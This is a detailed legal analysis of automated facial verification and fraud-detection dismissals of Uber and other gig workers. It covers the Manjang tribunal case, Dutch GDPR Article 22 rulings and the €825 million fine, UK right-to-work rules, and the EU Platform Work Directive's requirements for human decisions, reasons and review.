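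Uber's best argument was at the third step. If Manjang had passed all 36 computer checks, biased software could not have caused his removal, however badly it treated other Black couriers. One of his lawyers' two answers was that the records were incomplete, because the app sometimes rejected a selfie and asked for another without logging a failure. Uber's witness, Carlo Bruschetti, replied that these checks had not worked and had no effect on a courier's account. The repeated requests may have played no part in the removal, but they could still matter to the harassment claim. They could also explain why Manjang remembered constant trouble with checks that, according to Uber's records, he nearly always passed.

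Manjang's lawyers also amended the claim to argue, in the alternative, that human checks disadvantaged Black couriers as well, particularly when reviewers had no training in racial bias. They cited research on people's difficulty recognising faces of other races. Uber objected that this contradicted Manjang's original complaint that no human had looked at his photos. The judge allowed the amendment because Manjang was responding to Uber's new explanation.

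At the fourth step, Uber would have had to justify its practice. Keeping unvetted people off the platform is a legitimate aim. Uber would have found it harder to show that it was proportionate to close an account without first letting the courier explain the logins, since a phone call might have served that aim as well.

### The attempts to stop the case, and the settlement

In November 2021 Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claims, ending the case without a full hearing, or to make Manjang pay a £1,000 deposit to continue. A tribunal can strike out a claim only if it has "no reasonable prospect of success", and can order a deposit if the claim has "little" prospect of success. Uber argued that its record of his selfies (the "safety lens data") proved that he had misunderstood why he lost his account.

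Employment Judge Frazer refused both requests in July 2022. The selfie record was "only one piece of the puzzle", and Uber had produced no written policies and no documents about the suspicious logins. The judge held that it would be unfair to decide what had caused the removal before full disclosure, given that both sides agreed Uber had given Manjang the wrong reasons at the time.

Uber appealed, and the appeal judge paused the appeal so that the company could ask the tribunal to reconsider. In October 2023 Judge Frazer let the case proceed except for the allegation that Uber had discriminated by failing to explain itself in letters about the litigation. The judge removed that allegation because the law protects what parties do during proceedings. On victimisation, the judge found it at least arguable that Manjang's complaint of racism had prevented a further review.

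A 17-day final hearing was due in November 2024, but the parties settled in March 2024, while Manjang was still working for Uber Eats. Neither the Equality and Human Rights Commission's statement, *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, nor his solicitors' announcement gives the amount.

Because the case settled, no tribunal decided whether Uber's software or its reviewers rejected Black couriers more often, whether Uber could justify the checks, or whether someone had shared Manjang's account in April 2021. No full hearing tested Uber's login records, and the company reopened the account because it doubted the selfie failure, without having explained the logins. Manjang's employment status also remained undecided, and he would have had to show that the employment provisions he relied on covered him. Another courier bringing the same claim would have to start from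 the beginning, although the two rulings should make it harder for a company to end such a case early by producing a log.

### Who paid for the challenge

The EHRC, Britain's equality regulator, and the ADCU helped fund Manjang's case. The EHRC can give legal assistance to people who may have suffered discrimination. It said Uber had not told Manjang about the processes behind his suspension or given him an effective way to challenge it. Manjang said he could not have taken on such a large company without their help. Bates Wells, the law firm that represented him, said the case was still at a preliminary stage two and a half years after it began.

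The ADCU also published legal papers for a second claimant, Imran Javaid Raja, and campaigned against what it called racially biased face recognition. In October 2021 a separate union, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, announced a race discrimination claim for an Uber driver and said that at least 35 other drivers had lost their accounts through mistakes by the software. This is the union's count of disputed cases, not an error rate, but it suggests that Manjang's case was unusual mainly in how far it went.

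Few couriers could pay for a case like this themselves, and years of litigation over several months' earnings make little financial sense. A regulator can fund only a few test cases and will choose those that raise a wider question, such as race. A courier whom the software rejects because of a scratched camera loses the same income but is much less likely to find anyone to fund a case.

### A shaved head in India and a video queue in the US

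Some Uber drivers in India seem to have been locked out because their appearance had changed. Varsha Bansal reported in MIT Technology Review in December 2022 that Uber had blocked a driver in Hyderabad after his selfies failed. He thought the cause was his recently shaved head. In a survey of 150 Indian Uber drivers for the same article, almost half said that problems with a selfie had locked them out, temporarily or permanently. Many blamed a haircut, a beard or a shaved head, and about a quarter blamed poor light. The drivers were guessing, because the app didn't give a reason. A magazine's survey also can't establish a national rate.

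Manjang's legal route, discrimination law, would not have suited the Hyderabad driver. It protects people on grounds such as race, sex and religion, and shaving his head does not put a man in a protected group unless, perhaps, he did it for religious reasons. But like Manjang, the driver complains that the face in the picture was his own. He needs a quick way to prove that, whatever caused the mismatch.

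In the US, failed face checks have also delayed unemployment benefits. During the pandemic, about half the states used a private company, ID.me, to confirm claimants' identities. Applicants photographed an identity document and took a selfie. If the software couldn't match the two, they had to wait for a video call with ID.me's staff. Two congressional committees reported in November 2022 that the average wait had exceeded four hours in 14 states.

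These applicants had a stronger legal position than Manjang in one respect. Federal law requires states to offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose claim for unemployment benefit they deny, and the claimant does not first have to prove discrimination or employment status. But a person stuck in a video queue may not have received a denial. Until the contractor finishes its check and the state decides the claim, there is nothing to appeal, so the right to a hearing does little about delay.

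### More face checks in Britain since 2025

British platforms have greatly increased their face checks since Manjang settled, but have not expanded appeals to match. Just Eat moved from monthly to daily checks under a June 2025 government announcement, *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*, which gave the companies 90 days to introduce the stricter standard. The announcement contains no commitment to give reasons, a review or compensation to couriers who wrongly fail a check.

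For a Just Eat courier who works 250 days a year, the change means about 250 checks instead of 12. Just Eat hasn't published its error rate, but whatever it is, mistakes will rise roughly in line with the number of checks.

Ministers were responding to a real problem. Asylum seekers in the UK may not work for the first 12 months unless the government approves their application sooner. BBC News' *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers* describes concerns that some people living in asylum hotels were earning money through other people's accounts. Personnel Today reports that the three companies have removed thousands of people for illegal account sharing. It also reports a further agreement in which the government tells the companies where asylum hotels are, to help them find shared accounts and suspend them quickly.

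Location can be useful evidence, but a courier may live near one of these hotels or wait there for orders. Manjang's removal also relied partly on where and when someone had logged in. If a platform suspends an account over a suspicious location, another selfie may not resolve the suspicion, because an account holder can pass the check and then lend the account to someone else. An honest courier then needs to see the location records and explain them.

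Extending the illegal-working rules to gig work has added financial pressure. A first breach can cost up to £45,000 per worker, and the £60,000 maximum penalty is for repeat breaches, according to Howes Percival. Under the draft code, penalties for newly covered work applied only to people taken on from 1 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). A platform might still find it simpler to run the same checks on everyone.

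The draft code did include one safeguard for workers. Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules, Part 3* (2026) says an employer may compare a worker's face with the photo from the right-to-work check in person, by live video or with face recognition software. An employer that uses software must go through a registered provider and keep a record of the comparison. If the software can't confirm a match, the employer must give the worker a reasonable opportunity to prove their identity another way.

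For a courier with a new beard or a bad camera, that could help more than a formal appeal, because a five-minute video call would settle the matter. How much it helps depends on what counts as reasonable. A call the same evening would save most of the shift, but one the following week would cost the courier several days' pay, and Morgan Lewis mentions no deadline or compensation. The safeguard is also part of a one-off check before work begins, so it may not cover couriers who fail one of the daily selfie checks that platforms have since added.

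Keeping the comparison would have helped Manjang, whose case depended on a selfie that Uber at first could not view. The chance to prove his identity would have helped less, because by April 2021 Uber also suspected him of letting someone else use the account. Showing his passport on a video call would not have answered that accusation.

The new rules may be even harder on couriers who use substitutes lawfully. Morgan Lewis advises businesses to consider whether they need substitution and, if they keep it, to approve each substitute before they start work. A platform that follows this advice has less reason to assume that an unrecognized face belongs to an unregistered substitute, as Uber first did with Manjang. When the software wrongly rejects a face, the account holder has to answer for it.

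## Uber and Ola drivers before the Dutch courts and regulator

Manjang's settlement left open whether Uber may let software remove someone at all. Drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud raised a version of that question in the courts in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters, relying on the GDPR instead of discrimination law. In April 2023 an appeal court found that Uber had removed three of them by solely automated decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for letting software suspend and remove drivers between 2018 and 2022. Neither decision required Uber to restore anyone's account.

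### Early rulings on undisputed facts

The ADCU, the union that also helped fund Manjang's case, and other drivers' groups brought the lawsuits. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Hiessl, 2022), which surveys such cases in Europe, says the first lawsuit, from late 2020, apparently caught Uber off guard. Nobody appeared for the company, so the court issued a default judgment ordering it to reinstate six drivers. ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* also reports a penalty of €5,000 a day, up to €150,000.

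Hiessl dates the judgment to 24 February 2021. Hills (2021) reported it for ITV News on 14 April in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, and Uber said it had heard of the case only the week before. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Uber called the judgment "automatic and not considered". The drivers had made a similar complaint about Uber.

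Uber's protest had some merit, because a court that hears only one side can't test the evidence properly. This was the only one of the Dutch rulings to order reinstatement. Hiessl records the order and the protest, but not whether the six drivers ever worked for Uber again.

Uber had already won a contested case on the same question by the time the default judgment made the news. On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam court ruled on three more claims, two against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also had drivers in Britain. In the case about closed accounts, Uber said that its algorithm only signalled possible fraud and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to end the contract. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it. The drivers hadn't contested Uber's account, so the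 court concluded that people had made the decisions.

The drivers could hardly have known what happened inside Uber's risk team. Within about two weeks, the same court reached opposite answers on whether Uber's software dismissed drivers, and it did not examine how Uber dismissed them in either case.

The drivers did better against Ola, which used software to deduct money from their pay and impose penalties. The court found that these decisions were solely automated and serious enough to fall under Article 22. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, as far as he knew, no court had made such a finding about workers before.

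### Why the drivers asked for information

In the three contested cases, the drivers requested information under Article 15 of the GDPR. That article entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, if a company makes solely automated decisions about them, to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

Hiessl points out that even in the lawsuit about closed accounts, the drivers asked for information and did not ask the court to declare automated removal illegal. Their right to an explanation depended on whether software alone had removed them, so the court had to decide that. The judges did not consider whether one of Article 22's exceptions, such as necessity for a contract, might have made the removals lawful. The law firm BDK Advokati says in its summary, *Uber judgment*, that the appeal court found a breach of Article 22, which seems to overstate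 what the court had to decide.

One reason drivers who lose their income sue for an explanation is that they can't answer an accusation of fraud without details. Hiessl suggests another reason, that unions aren't convinced human managers would treat their members any better, so they first want decisions to be transparent and predictable. In a German case about an Amazon warehouse, employee representatives told the court that they preferred an algorithm they understood to the judgment of supervisors. A driver who wins an order for information receives an explanation and some data, but must then start a new dispute to get the account back.

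### How the appeal court tested Uber's human review

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case concerning four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. Uber had sent each driver a message saying that it had closed the account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only the message to driver 3 described what the driver had supposedly done.

According to BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that its fraud-detection software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, these employees had to look beyond the software's findings for facts that would confirm or rule out fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the team worked in Kraków and, Uber said, investigated every case by hand.

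On paper this resembles human review. The court drew on guidelines from Europe's data protection regulators, under which a person's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. It required a reviewer who was qualified and informed, and competent to decide after considering all the relevant sources. The judges then looked for evidence of what the reviewers had done in these cases, and found very little:

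- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about drivers 1, 2 and 4.
- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.
- The court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had called after a warning and a block, and whose accounts it had then kept or closed because of the conversation.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review by its employees in Kraków to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The employees may have examined each file thoroughly, but Uber didn't prove that they had.

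The burden of proof therefore decided much of the case. Hiessl explains that the drivers first had to make a plausible case, which they could do by saying that nobody had heard them before the decision. Uber then had to rebut it in detail. That seems fair, since only Uber knew what its reviewers did, and it corrects a weakness of the 2021 ruling, which had held the drivers' silence against them. But the approach depends on Dutch procedural law, and Hiessl warns that workers in other countries may find it hard to prove that no serious review took place.

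Driver 3 lost because Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account. Nobody disputed this, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. An interview is reasonable evidence of human involvement, because an interviewer who has to listen to the driver's answers has a chance to change their mind. It isn't proof, since the interviewer might be reading from a script and have no power to keep the account open. Still, telephoning the driver first is a fairly easy way for a platform to start showing human involvement. Uber's support agent told Manjang in 2021 that he would not get a phone call, although an interview later won the company its case against driver 3.

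Glovo, a delivery company, also made a weaker argument, telling the Italian data protection authority that people had set its algorithm's parameters and could correct the results. If setting the parameters were enough, hardly any software decision would count as solely automated. The authority rejected the argument in 2021, noting that the corrections concerned only a small minority of riders.

### Whether a temporary block is serious enough

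The appeal court readily found that closing the drivers' accounts had the significant effect that Article 22 requires, because Uber had ended the contract and the drivers could no longer work through its app. The two courts disagreed about whether suspensions also had that effect.

In 2021 the lower court held that temporarily blocking a driver on suspicion of fraud did not affect the driver enough. It relied on the regulators' guidelines, which mention decisions with a "prolonged or permanent impact". The appeal court read the same guidelines and disagreed. According to Hiessl, the appeal court reasoned that access to rides and the level of pay determine whether someone can make a living from the app.

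That reasoning should also help a courier whom the app locks out after a failed selfie, since the courier loses the same access. The drivers in Amsterdam were contesting fraud flags, though, so the court did not rule on face checks. Hiessl's account also doesn't mention a minimum length for a block. A ten-minute block is surely different from a ten-day one, and a platform could reasonably argue that it doesn't matter much.

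Uber and other operators in London reported some drivers to Transport for London, which licenses drivers, for alleged fraud such as lending out their accounts. Hiessl describes several cases in which the agency withdrew a driver's licence on the strength of such a report, without investigating further. The driver then couldn't work for Bolt or any other ride-hailing company. Decisions in 2021 ordered the agency to restore the licences.

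### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

Uber's main defence against giving reasons was that the information would help fraudsters evade its systems and competitors copy them. The judges accepted that platforms have a legitimate interest in protecting fraud detection, partly because licensing authorities expect them to prevent fraud.

The court distinguished the right to a copy of personal data from the right to an explanation. The GDPR limits the right to a copy if the copy would harm other people's rights, but that limit does not apply to the right to an explanation. Other provisions allow a company to restrict the explanation where this is necessary and proportionate. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, reports that the court considered a complete refusal neither necessary nor proportionate. Uber could protect its trade secrets and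 still explain part of what it did.

The court also held that a company must at least tell the person which factors it took into account and how much weight they had in general, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. It doesn't have to hand over source code or other technical details. A list of inputs alone isn't enough, because a driver told that Uber considers "location, trips and cancellations" can't tell which one led to the accusation.

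Drivers 1, 2 and 4, but not driver 3, won this explanation and access to the personal data behind the decisions. In the other two cases, the court ordered Uber to explain how it matches drivers with passengers and sets fares. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Ola had to give meaningful information about drivers' "earnings profiles" and "fraud probability scores", which it used to allocate work. Both companies also had to show drivers the full wording of passengers' ratings, without identifying the passenger or the trip. This gives a driver with a falling average something to respond to, but a complaint about rudeness is hard to rebut without knowing which trip it concerns.

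Drivers in the parallel Uber case also asked about fraud detection, but the court refused their request because the system had not yet affected them, and they could only cite what had happened to colleagues. A driver therefore can't use this right to find out what the software flags as fraud until they have been accused of it.

Metikoš criticises the judgments for limiting the explanation to solely automated decisions. In many cases a person formally decides but relies mostly on an algorithm, and the people affected need an explanation then too. The Austrian regulator took the broader view in 2020 and granted a request although the decision was not fully automated. Under the narrow reading, Uber can avoid explaining its fraud score by putting a competent reviewer between the score and the driver. The driver gains a real review, which may be worth more than an explanation. But a reviewer who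 starts from the software's fraud accusation can be just as wrong as the software, and the driver then has less information for the appeal.

Italian law offers a simpler model. Days before the Amsterdam judgments, a Palermo court ruled on a similar request against Uber Eats under a law that lists what companies must tell workers about their algorithms. The law doesn't require workers to show that a decision was solely automated or had a significant effect. Hiessl contrasts the ease of that ruling with the long analysis the Dutch judges needed.

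### The €584,000 penalty

Uber had one to two months to comply. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that it still hadn't done so for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to the union ADCU's account, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had only sent more information about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed, and had again argued that the decisions weren't automated.

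The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, rejected this and held that Uber owed the drivers €584,000, a penalty of €4,000 a day for 146 days. She let the penalty keep growing without a cap until Uber complied. She thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business makes money.

Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that Uber had sufficiently explained its decision about a third driver, which the union's account leaves out. Uber had told him that an automated rule compared the trips he completed with the cancelled trips for which he collected a fee. He had collected an unusual number of cancellation fees in a short time, so the rule flagged possible fraud.

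This explanation takes a few sentences and reveals no code. An honest driver can use it to look up the cancellations and show that the passengers never turned up. A dishonest driver might learn to space out his cancellations, which is a real drawback, but he presumably already knew that Uber might notice him collecting fees for trips he never intended to make. If Uber could safely explain this rule, its claim that it had to withhold an explanation from the other two drivers looks weak.

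A penalty like this gives drivers strong leverage. Getting it took two and a half years from the first ruling, with support from a union and a specialist lawyer, and the drivers still had to challenge the removals themselves.

### How a French complaint led to the fine

Meanwhile, Europe's data protection authorities were handling a separate complaint. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and it extended the complaint in 2021. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the complaint covered automated suspensions and removals, poor information for drivers, and transfers of their data outside the EU.

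Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment leads a cross-border case. For Uber that is the Dutch AP, so the French regulator passed the file on and cooperated in the investigation. The complaint has now led to three fines:

| Decision | Fine | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failure to inform drivers properly |
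| July 2024 | €290 million | Unlawful transfers of drivers' data outside the EU |
| August 2026 | €824.99 million | Solely automated decisions and insufficient information about them |

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* officially summarizes the latest decision. It uses "deactivation" for both temporary and permanent blocks. The AP found that Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts without human involvement when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

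Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber's systems flagged some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. A closed road could explain the detour, and a flat tyre the cancellation. A short phone call might settle the question, but software that has only the route and the cancellation to go on would have trouble telling these drivers from cheats.

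The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which was about €44.5 billion. PPC Land, a trade news site, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of that, or 46% of the maximum, since the GDPR caps such fines at 4% of turnover. Only the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 is larger. The choice of year matters because the violations ended in 2022 and Uber has grown since.

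When the fine became public on 21 August, neither the AP nor Uber had released the full decision, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The published summaries omit details that matter to drivers elsewhere, including the number of suspensions, their usual length, and how the AP answered any claim that automatic blocks were necessary for Uber's contracts with drivers. The AP has also not divided the fine between the automated decisions and the poor information.

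### Uber's reply

Uber disputes the facts as well as the amount. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never permanently closed such an account without human review. This is consistent with the AP's finding of only temporary blocks in the fraud cases. Uber and the AP disagree over whether a brief loss of work is significant enough for Article 22. The appeal court's 2023 view supports the AP, but Uber can cite the lower court, which took the opposite view. The length of the blocks should matter here, and Uber could strengthen its case considerably by publishing it.

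The AP says software sometimes permanently removed drivers for low ratings, while Uber told Sterling that it had never automated a permanent removal. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports Uber's statement slightly differently, as saying that it no longer removes people permanently by automated means alone, which suggests that it once did. But both versions are reporters' paraphrases, so the difference may not mean much. Records of who handled each removal would be far better evidence, and the court hearing Uber's appeal can ask for them.

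Uber also says the fine is disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver, but the count covers only one of the five years and one kind of decision. It leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the AP has not published a total for them. More than 126 drivers joined the French complaint alone, although some may not have lost their accounts over ratings. Without the missing numbers, nobody outside the case can tell how much harm the fine is supposed to reflect.

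Uber told ABC News that the policies were "historic" and that it had ended them years ago (*Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). It now offers human review and a chance to appeal. The AP agrees that the violations have stopped. In Britain, where the AP has no jurisdiction, a failed selfie check still leads to an immediate suspension, so Uber has evidently not stopped automatic blocks everywhere.

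Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board said there was no final court decision. Uber is also still fighting the 2023 and 2024 fines. Such appeals often succeed at least in part. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced. It is therefore not certain that Uber will pay the €825 million.

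### Compensation for drivers

Even if the fine stands, it goes to the Dutch state, so drivers who lost income have to claim it separately. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Sterling in August 2026 that it was preparing a class action against Uber to seek compensation. The drivers would still have to prove what each suspension cost them. A driver blocked for two days could estimate the loss from earlier weeks, but the calculation is harder for someone who was removed in 2019 and then found other work.

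A different class action has got further, but it concerns pay. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a Dutch court summons, sets out a claim for people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020, alleging that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate trips. Economists hired by the claimants estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch sample came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The claim also covers data transfers to the US. It doesn't seek compensation for suspended or closed accounts, so a driver whose only complaint is a wrongful suspension gains little from it.

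If the court accepts the argument about pay, Article 22 will apply to much more of a platform's daily work. Hiessl saw the difficulty after the 2023 judgments, in which the appeal court treated pricing and matching as significant decisions. No one can review every trip offer by hand in the few seconds before a driver accepts it, and drivers would not benefit from a ban on automatic matching. Decisions to remove a driver are much rarer, and a person has time to review them first.

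### Proposals to change the rule

In March 2025 the AP opened a consultation on draft guidance, summarised by PPC Land, that is meant to define meaningful human intervention more precisely. Under the draft, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. Writing that authority into a job description is therefore not enough. If a platform's reviewers confirmed every one of 10,000 fraud flags, they would probably not be doing their job, because software that has to tell a fraudulent detour from one forced by a closed road is unlikely to be right every time.

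According to Hiessl, the legal adviser to the EU's Court of Justice similarly argued, in an opinion on a credit-scoring case, that a decision is still automated if internal guidelines practically force an employee to approve what the algorithm found. A company's targets could have the same effect, for instance if agents have to close forty cases an hour.

In April 2026 the AP published a second draft, on explanations. It deals with the questions that divided Uber and its drivers in 2023, such as how specific an explanation must be and how much a company may withhold as a trade secret. In a survey the AP published the same month, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

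While the AP was adopting a stricter reading of Article 22, the European Commission proposed to relax the rule. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws published on 19 November 2025, would replace the article's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. PPC Land still described it as a proposal in August 2026, and it will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree.

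The most important change for drivers concerns the exception for contracts. At present, a driver can argue that an automated decision isn't necessary if a person could have made it. The proposal would explicitly let a company rely on software alone even if a human could decide. PPC Land concludes that the Uber case would have looked different under that text. This seems right for the automated suspensions, though Uber would still have had to show that it needed to suspend people at all. The finding that it gave drivers too little information would probably have stood. People who work through apps would also have the EU's separate directive on platform work, so a weaker Article 22 would harm them less than someone refused a loan.

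One argument for the change is that a strict reading of Article 22 makes instant blocks legally risky, even in emergencies. If a thief is using a driver's account to pick up passengers, blocking it immediately is safer than waiting for a reviewer. But the drivers in these cases were not objecting to such emergency blocks. Uber had told them that their removal was final. If it had suspended them and waited a few hours for their answers before deciding, it would have put few passengers at risk.

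The UK has already loosened its own version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts the general restriction on significant decisions made by software alone. Companies may make such decisions on nearly any lawful basis for using the data, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. In 2023, the ADCU criticised an earlier bill with similar aims, saying it would dismantle the few protections workers had against automated decisions.

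A platform can probably block a British driver accused of taking detours before hearing the driver's side. The driver's protection then depends on how soon a competent person responds, and the Act sets no fixed deadline. The Act keeps stricter conditions for sensitive data such as biometrics, so a courier locked out by facial verification may have a stronger claim than one blocked over GPS records, even if both lose the same amount of work. Manjang's removal involved both logins and a selfie, and lawyers could argue at length about which conditions would apply to a case like his.

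## The EU Platform Work Directive: human decisions, reasons and review

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, Uber and its drivers had to argue over whether software alone had made a decision and whether a short block was serious enough to count. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes much of that argument unnecessary by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Most workers also get written reasons and, if they ask for a review, a reply within two weeks. But member states have to turn the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 did so by the deadline of 2 December 2026.

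### Who has these rights

The directive's rules on employment status help people whom platforms wrongly class as self-employed. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The rules on automated systems, in Articles 7 to 11, also protect people who really are self-employed. A courier can therefore demand reasons for a suspension without first winning a lawsuit over her status.

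A company counts as a platform if it provides a service electronically at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor the workers or to take or support decisions about them. Home-rental sites and resale marketplaces do not count. The company can be based anywhere, as long as the work takes place in the EU. Someone who works through an intermediary, such as a firm that supplies drivers to Uber, must have the same protection as someone with a direct contract.

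The rights to reasons and review in Article 11 don't apply to the "business users" whom Wang describes, which could be a large exception. They must use the complaint rules in an older EU regulation, though a person must still make the decision to suspend them under Article 10. A platform that insists its couriers are independent businesses has a motive to classify them as business users, and courts may have to decide who qualifies.

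### Limits on face checks and other data

Article 7 protects the courier from the start of recruitment. A platform's automated systems may not process data about her emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about her unless she is working or offering to work. They may not predict whether she will join a union or take part in collective action, or infer characteristics such as her ethnic origin, migration status or health.

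The article also bans the use of software to establish her identity by comparing her biometric data with a database of people. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, distinguish this one-to-many identification from one-to-one verification, which remains legal if it complies with the GDPR and other law. The daily selfie check can therefore continue, but a platform may not search all its stored faces for banned workers who have returned under new names.

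Platforms may even need a new legal basis for the selfie checks they use to verify workers' identity. Under the Directive's recitals, platforms should not rely on workers' consent, even the explicit consent that the GDPR accepts for biometric data. Although recitals guide courts without binding them, a platform that has relied on consent might be safer with another basis, such as a national law that requires identity checks in the public interest.

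The ban on inferring ethnic origin also limits how platforms can test for bias. A platform could not use software to guess couriers' race from their selfies, even to find out whether the checks fail more often for Black couriers. It could probably still ask volunteers to state their race, since that involves no inference.

### Information and evaluation before a dispute

A platform must assess the data protection risks of its automated systems, ask workers and their representatives for their views, and give the representatives the assessment. It must also tell each worker in writing which systems it uses, what data and main parameters those systems use, and how much weight the parameters have. This information must include the grounds for restricting, suspending or closing an account. Workers get a concise version by default and a detailed one if they ask.

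The Amsterdam court refused some drivers' request for information about Uber's fraud detection because the system had not yet affected them. Article 9 of the directive lets workers ask for such information before anyone accuses them. It has no express exception for fraud signals, although a platform could argue that the "main parameters" don't include the exact number of cancellations that triggers a flag. That limit seems sensible because drivers would learn that collecting many cancellation fees looks suspicious without cheats learning how many they could safely collect.

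At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including whether it treats them equally, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The staff responsible need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If the staff find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or switching it off.

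Workers can ask for information on the evaluation. This could have helped Manjang, who never obtained the pass rates of Uber's checks. But Article 10 doesn't require platforms to publish error rates or break them down by group, so an evaluation could cover working hours thoroughly but be nearly useless for assessing facial verification.

### Who may block an account

Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any equally harmful decision, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule sets no minimum duration for a restriction, and the recitals define a restriction as any limitation on someone's ability to work through the account. The dispute in the Dutch courts over whether a temporary block is serious enough should therefore matter much less. On a plain reading, an app may no longer lock a courier out automatically when her selfie check fails.

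Platforms will probably dispute this reading. They could argue that asking for a better picture doesn't suspend a worker's account, just as a cash machine that rejects a mistyped PIN doesn't close a bank account. That is convincing if she can retake the selfie in ten seconds, but much less so once she has been unable to work for an hour. The directive doesn't specify when a failed login becomes a restriction.

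The directive also has no exception for emergencies. If a thief logs in to a driver's account at two in the morning, a person at the platform has to make the decision to block it. National laws or courts might allow a brief automatic hold until a person can decide, but platforms can't count on that yet.

Round-the-clock review need not be very expensive. If an app has 100,000 couriers who each take 250 selfie checks a year, and 0.5% of the checks fail for any reason, there will be about 340 failures a day. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 57 hours, or about seven eight-hour shifts. The platform would need more reviewers on Friday evenings, and fraud cases would take longer, but a company of that size could afford the staff.

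### When a person clicks "approve"

Suppose software flags our courier's account as shared and recommends closing it, and an agent clicks "approve" after four seconds. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, her right to contest the decision depends on whether that click was real human involvement. Under the directive, she has the same rights to reasons and review however carefully the agent checked the recommendation, because those rights cover decisions that software takes or supports.

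It is less clear whether the agent's four-second click satisfies the directive's own requirement of a human decision. Article 10 requires the staff who oversee the systems to have competence, training and authority, and Article 11 requires the same of the people who explain decisions to workers. Article 10(5) requires only that a human being take the decision, so a platform could argue that the agent's click is enough.

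The better argument is that a token click isn't a decision. The recitals present the rule as an addition to the GDPR's safeguards, so it would be odd if a click that doesn't count as human involvement under the GDPR were enough here. If courts agree, they will still have to decide how much the agent must read and whether the agent must hear from the courier first. The directive doesn't give her a right to be heard before the decision.

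### Reasons, review and correction

When a person decides to suspend the courier, the platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can also ask for an explanation of smaller decisions that software took or supported, and discuss the facts with a contact person. The contact person must have the authority to clarify what happened, but the directive doesn't say they must be able to reopen the account.

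The courier can then request a review, and national law may let a representative do so for her. The platform has to send a precise, substantiated reply in writing. These are the time limits in Articles 9 to 11:

| Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Inform applicants about automated systems used in recruitment | Before recruitment or selection starts |
| Inform workers about automated systems | By the first working day; before changes affecting working conditions, the organisation of work or monitoring; and at any time on request |
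| Inform workers' representatives | Before using the systems, before the same kinds of change, and at any time on request |
| Evaluate the effects of decisions | Regularly, and at least every two years |
| Explain a decision | Without undue delay |
| Give written reasons for a suspension, closure, refusal of pay or similar decision | Without undue delay, and at the latest on the date it takes effect |
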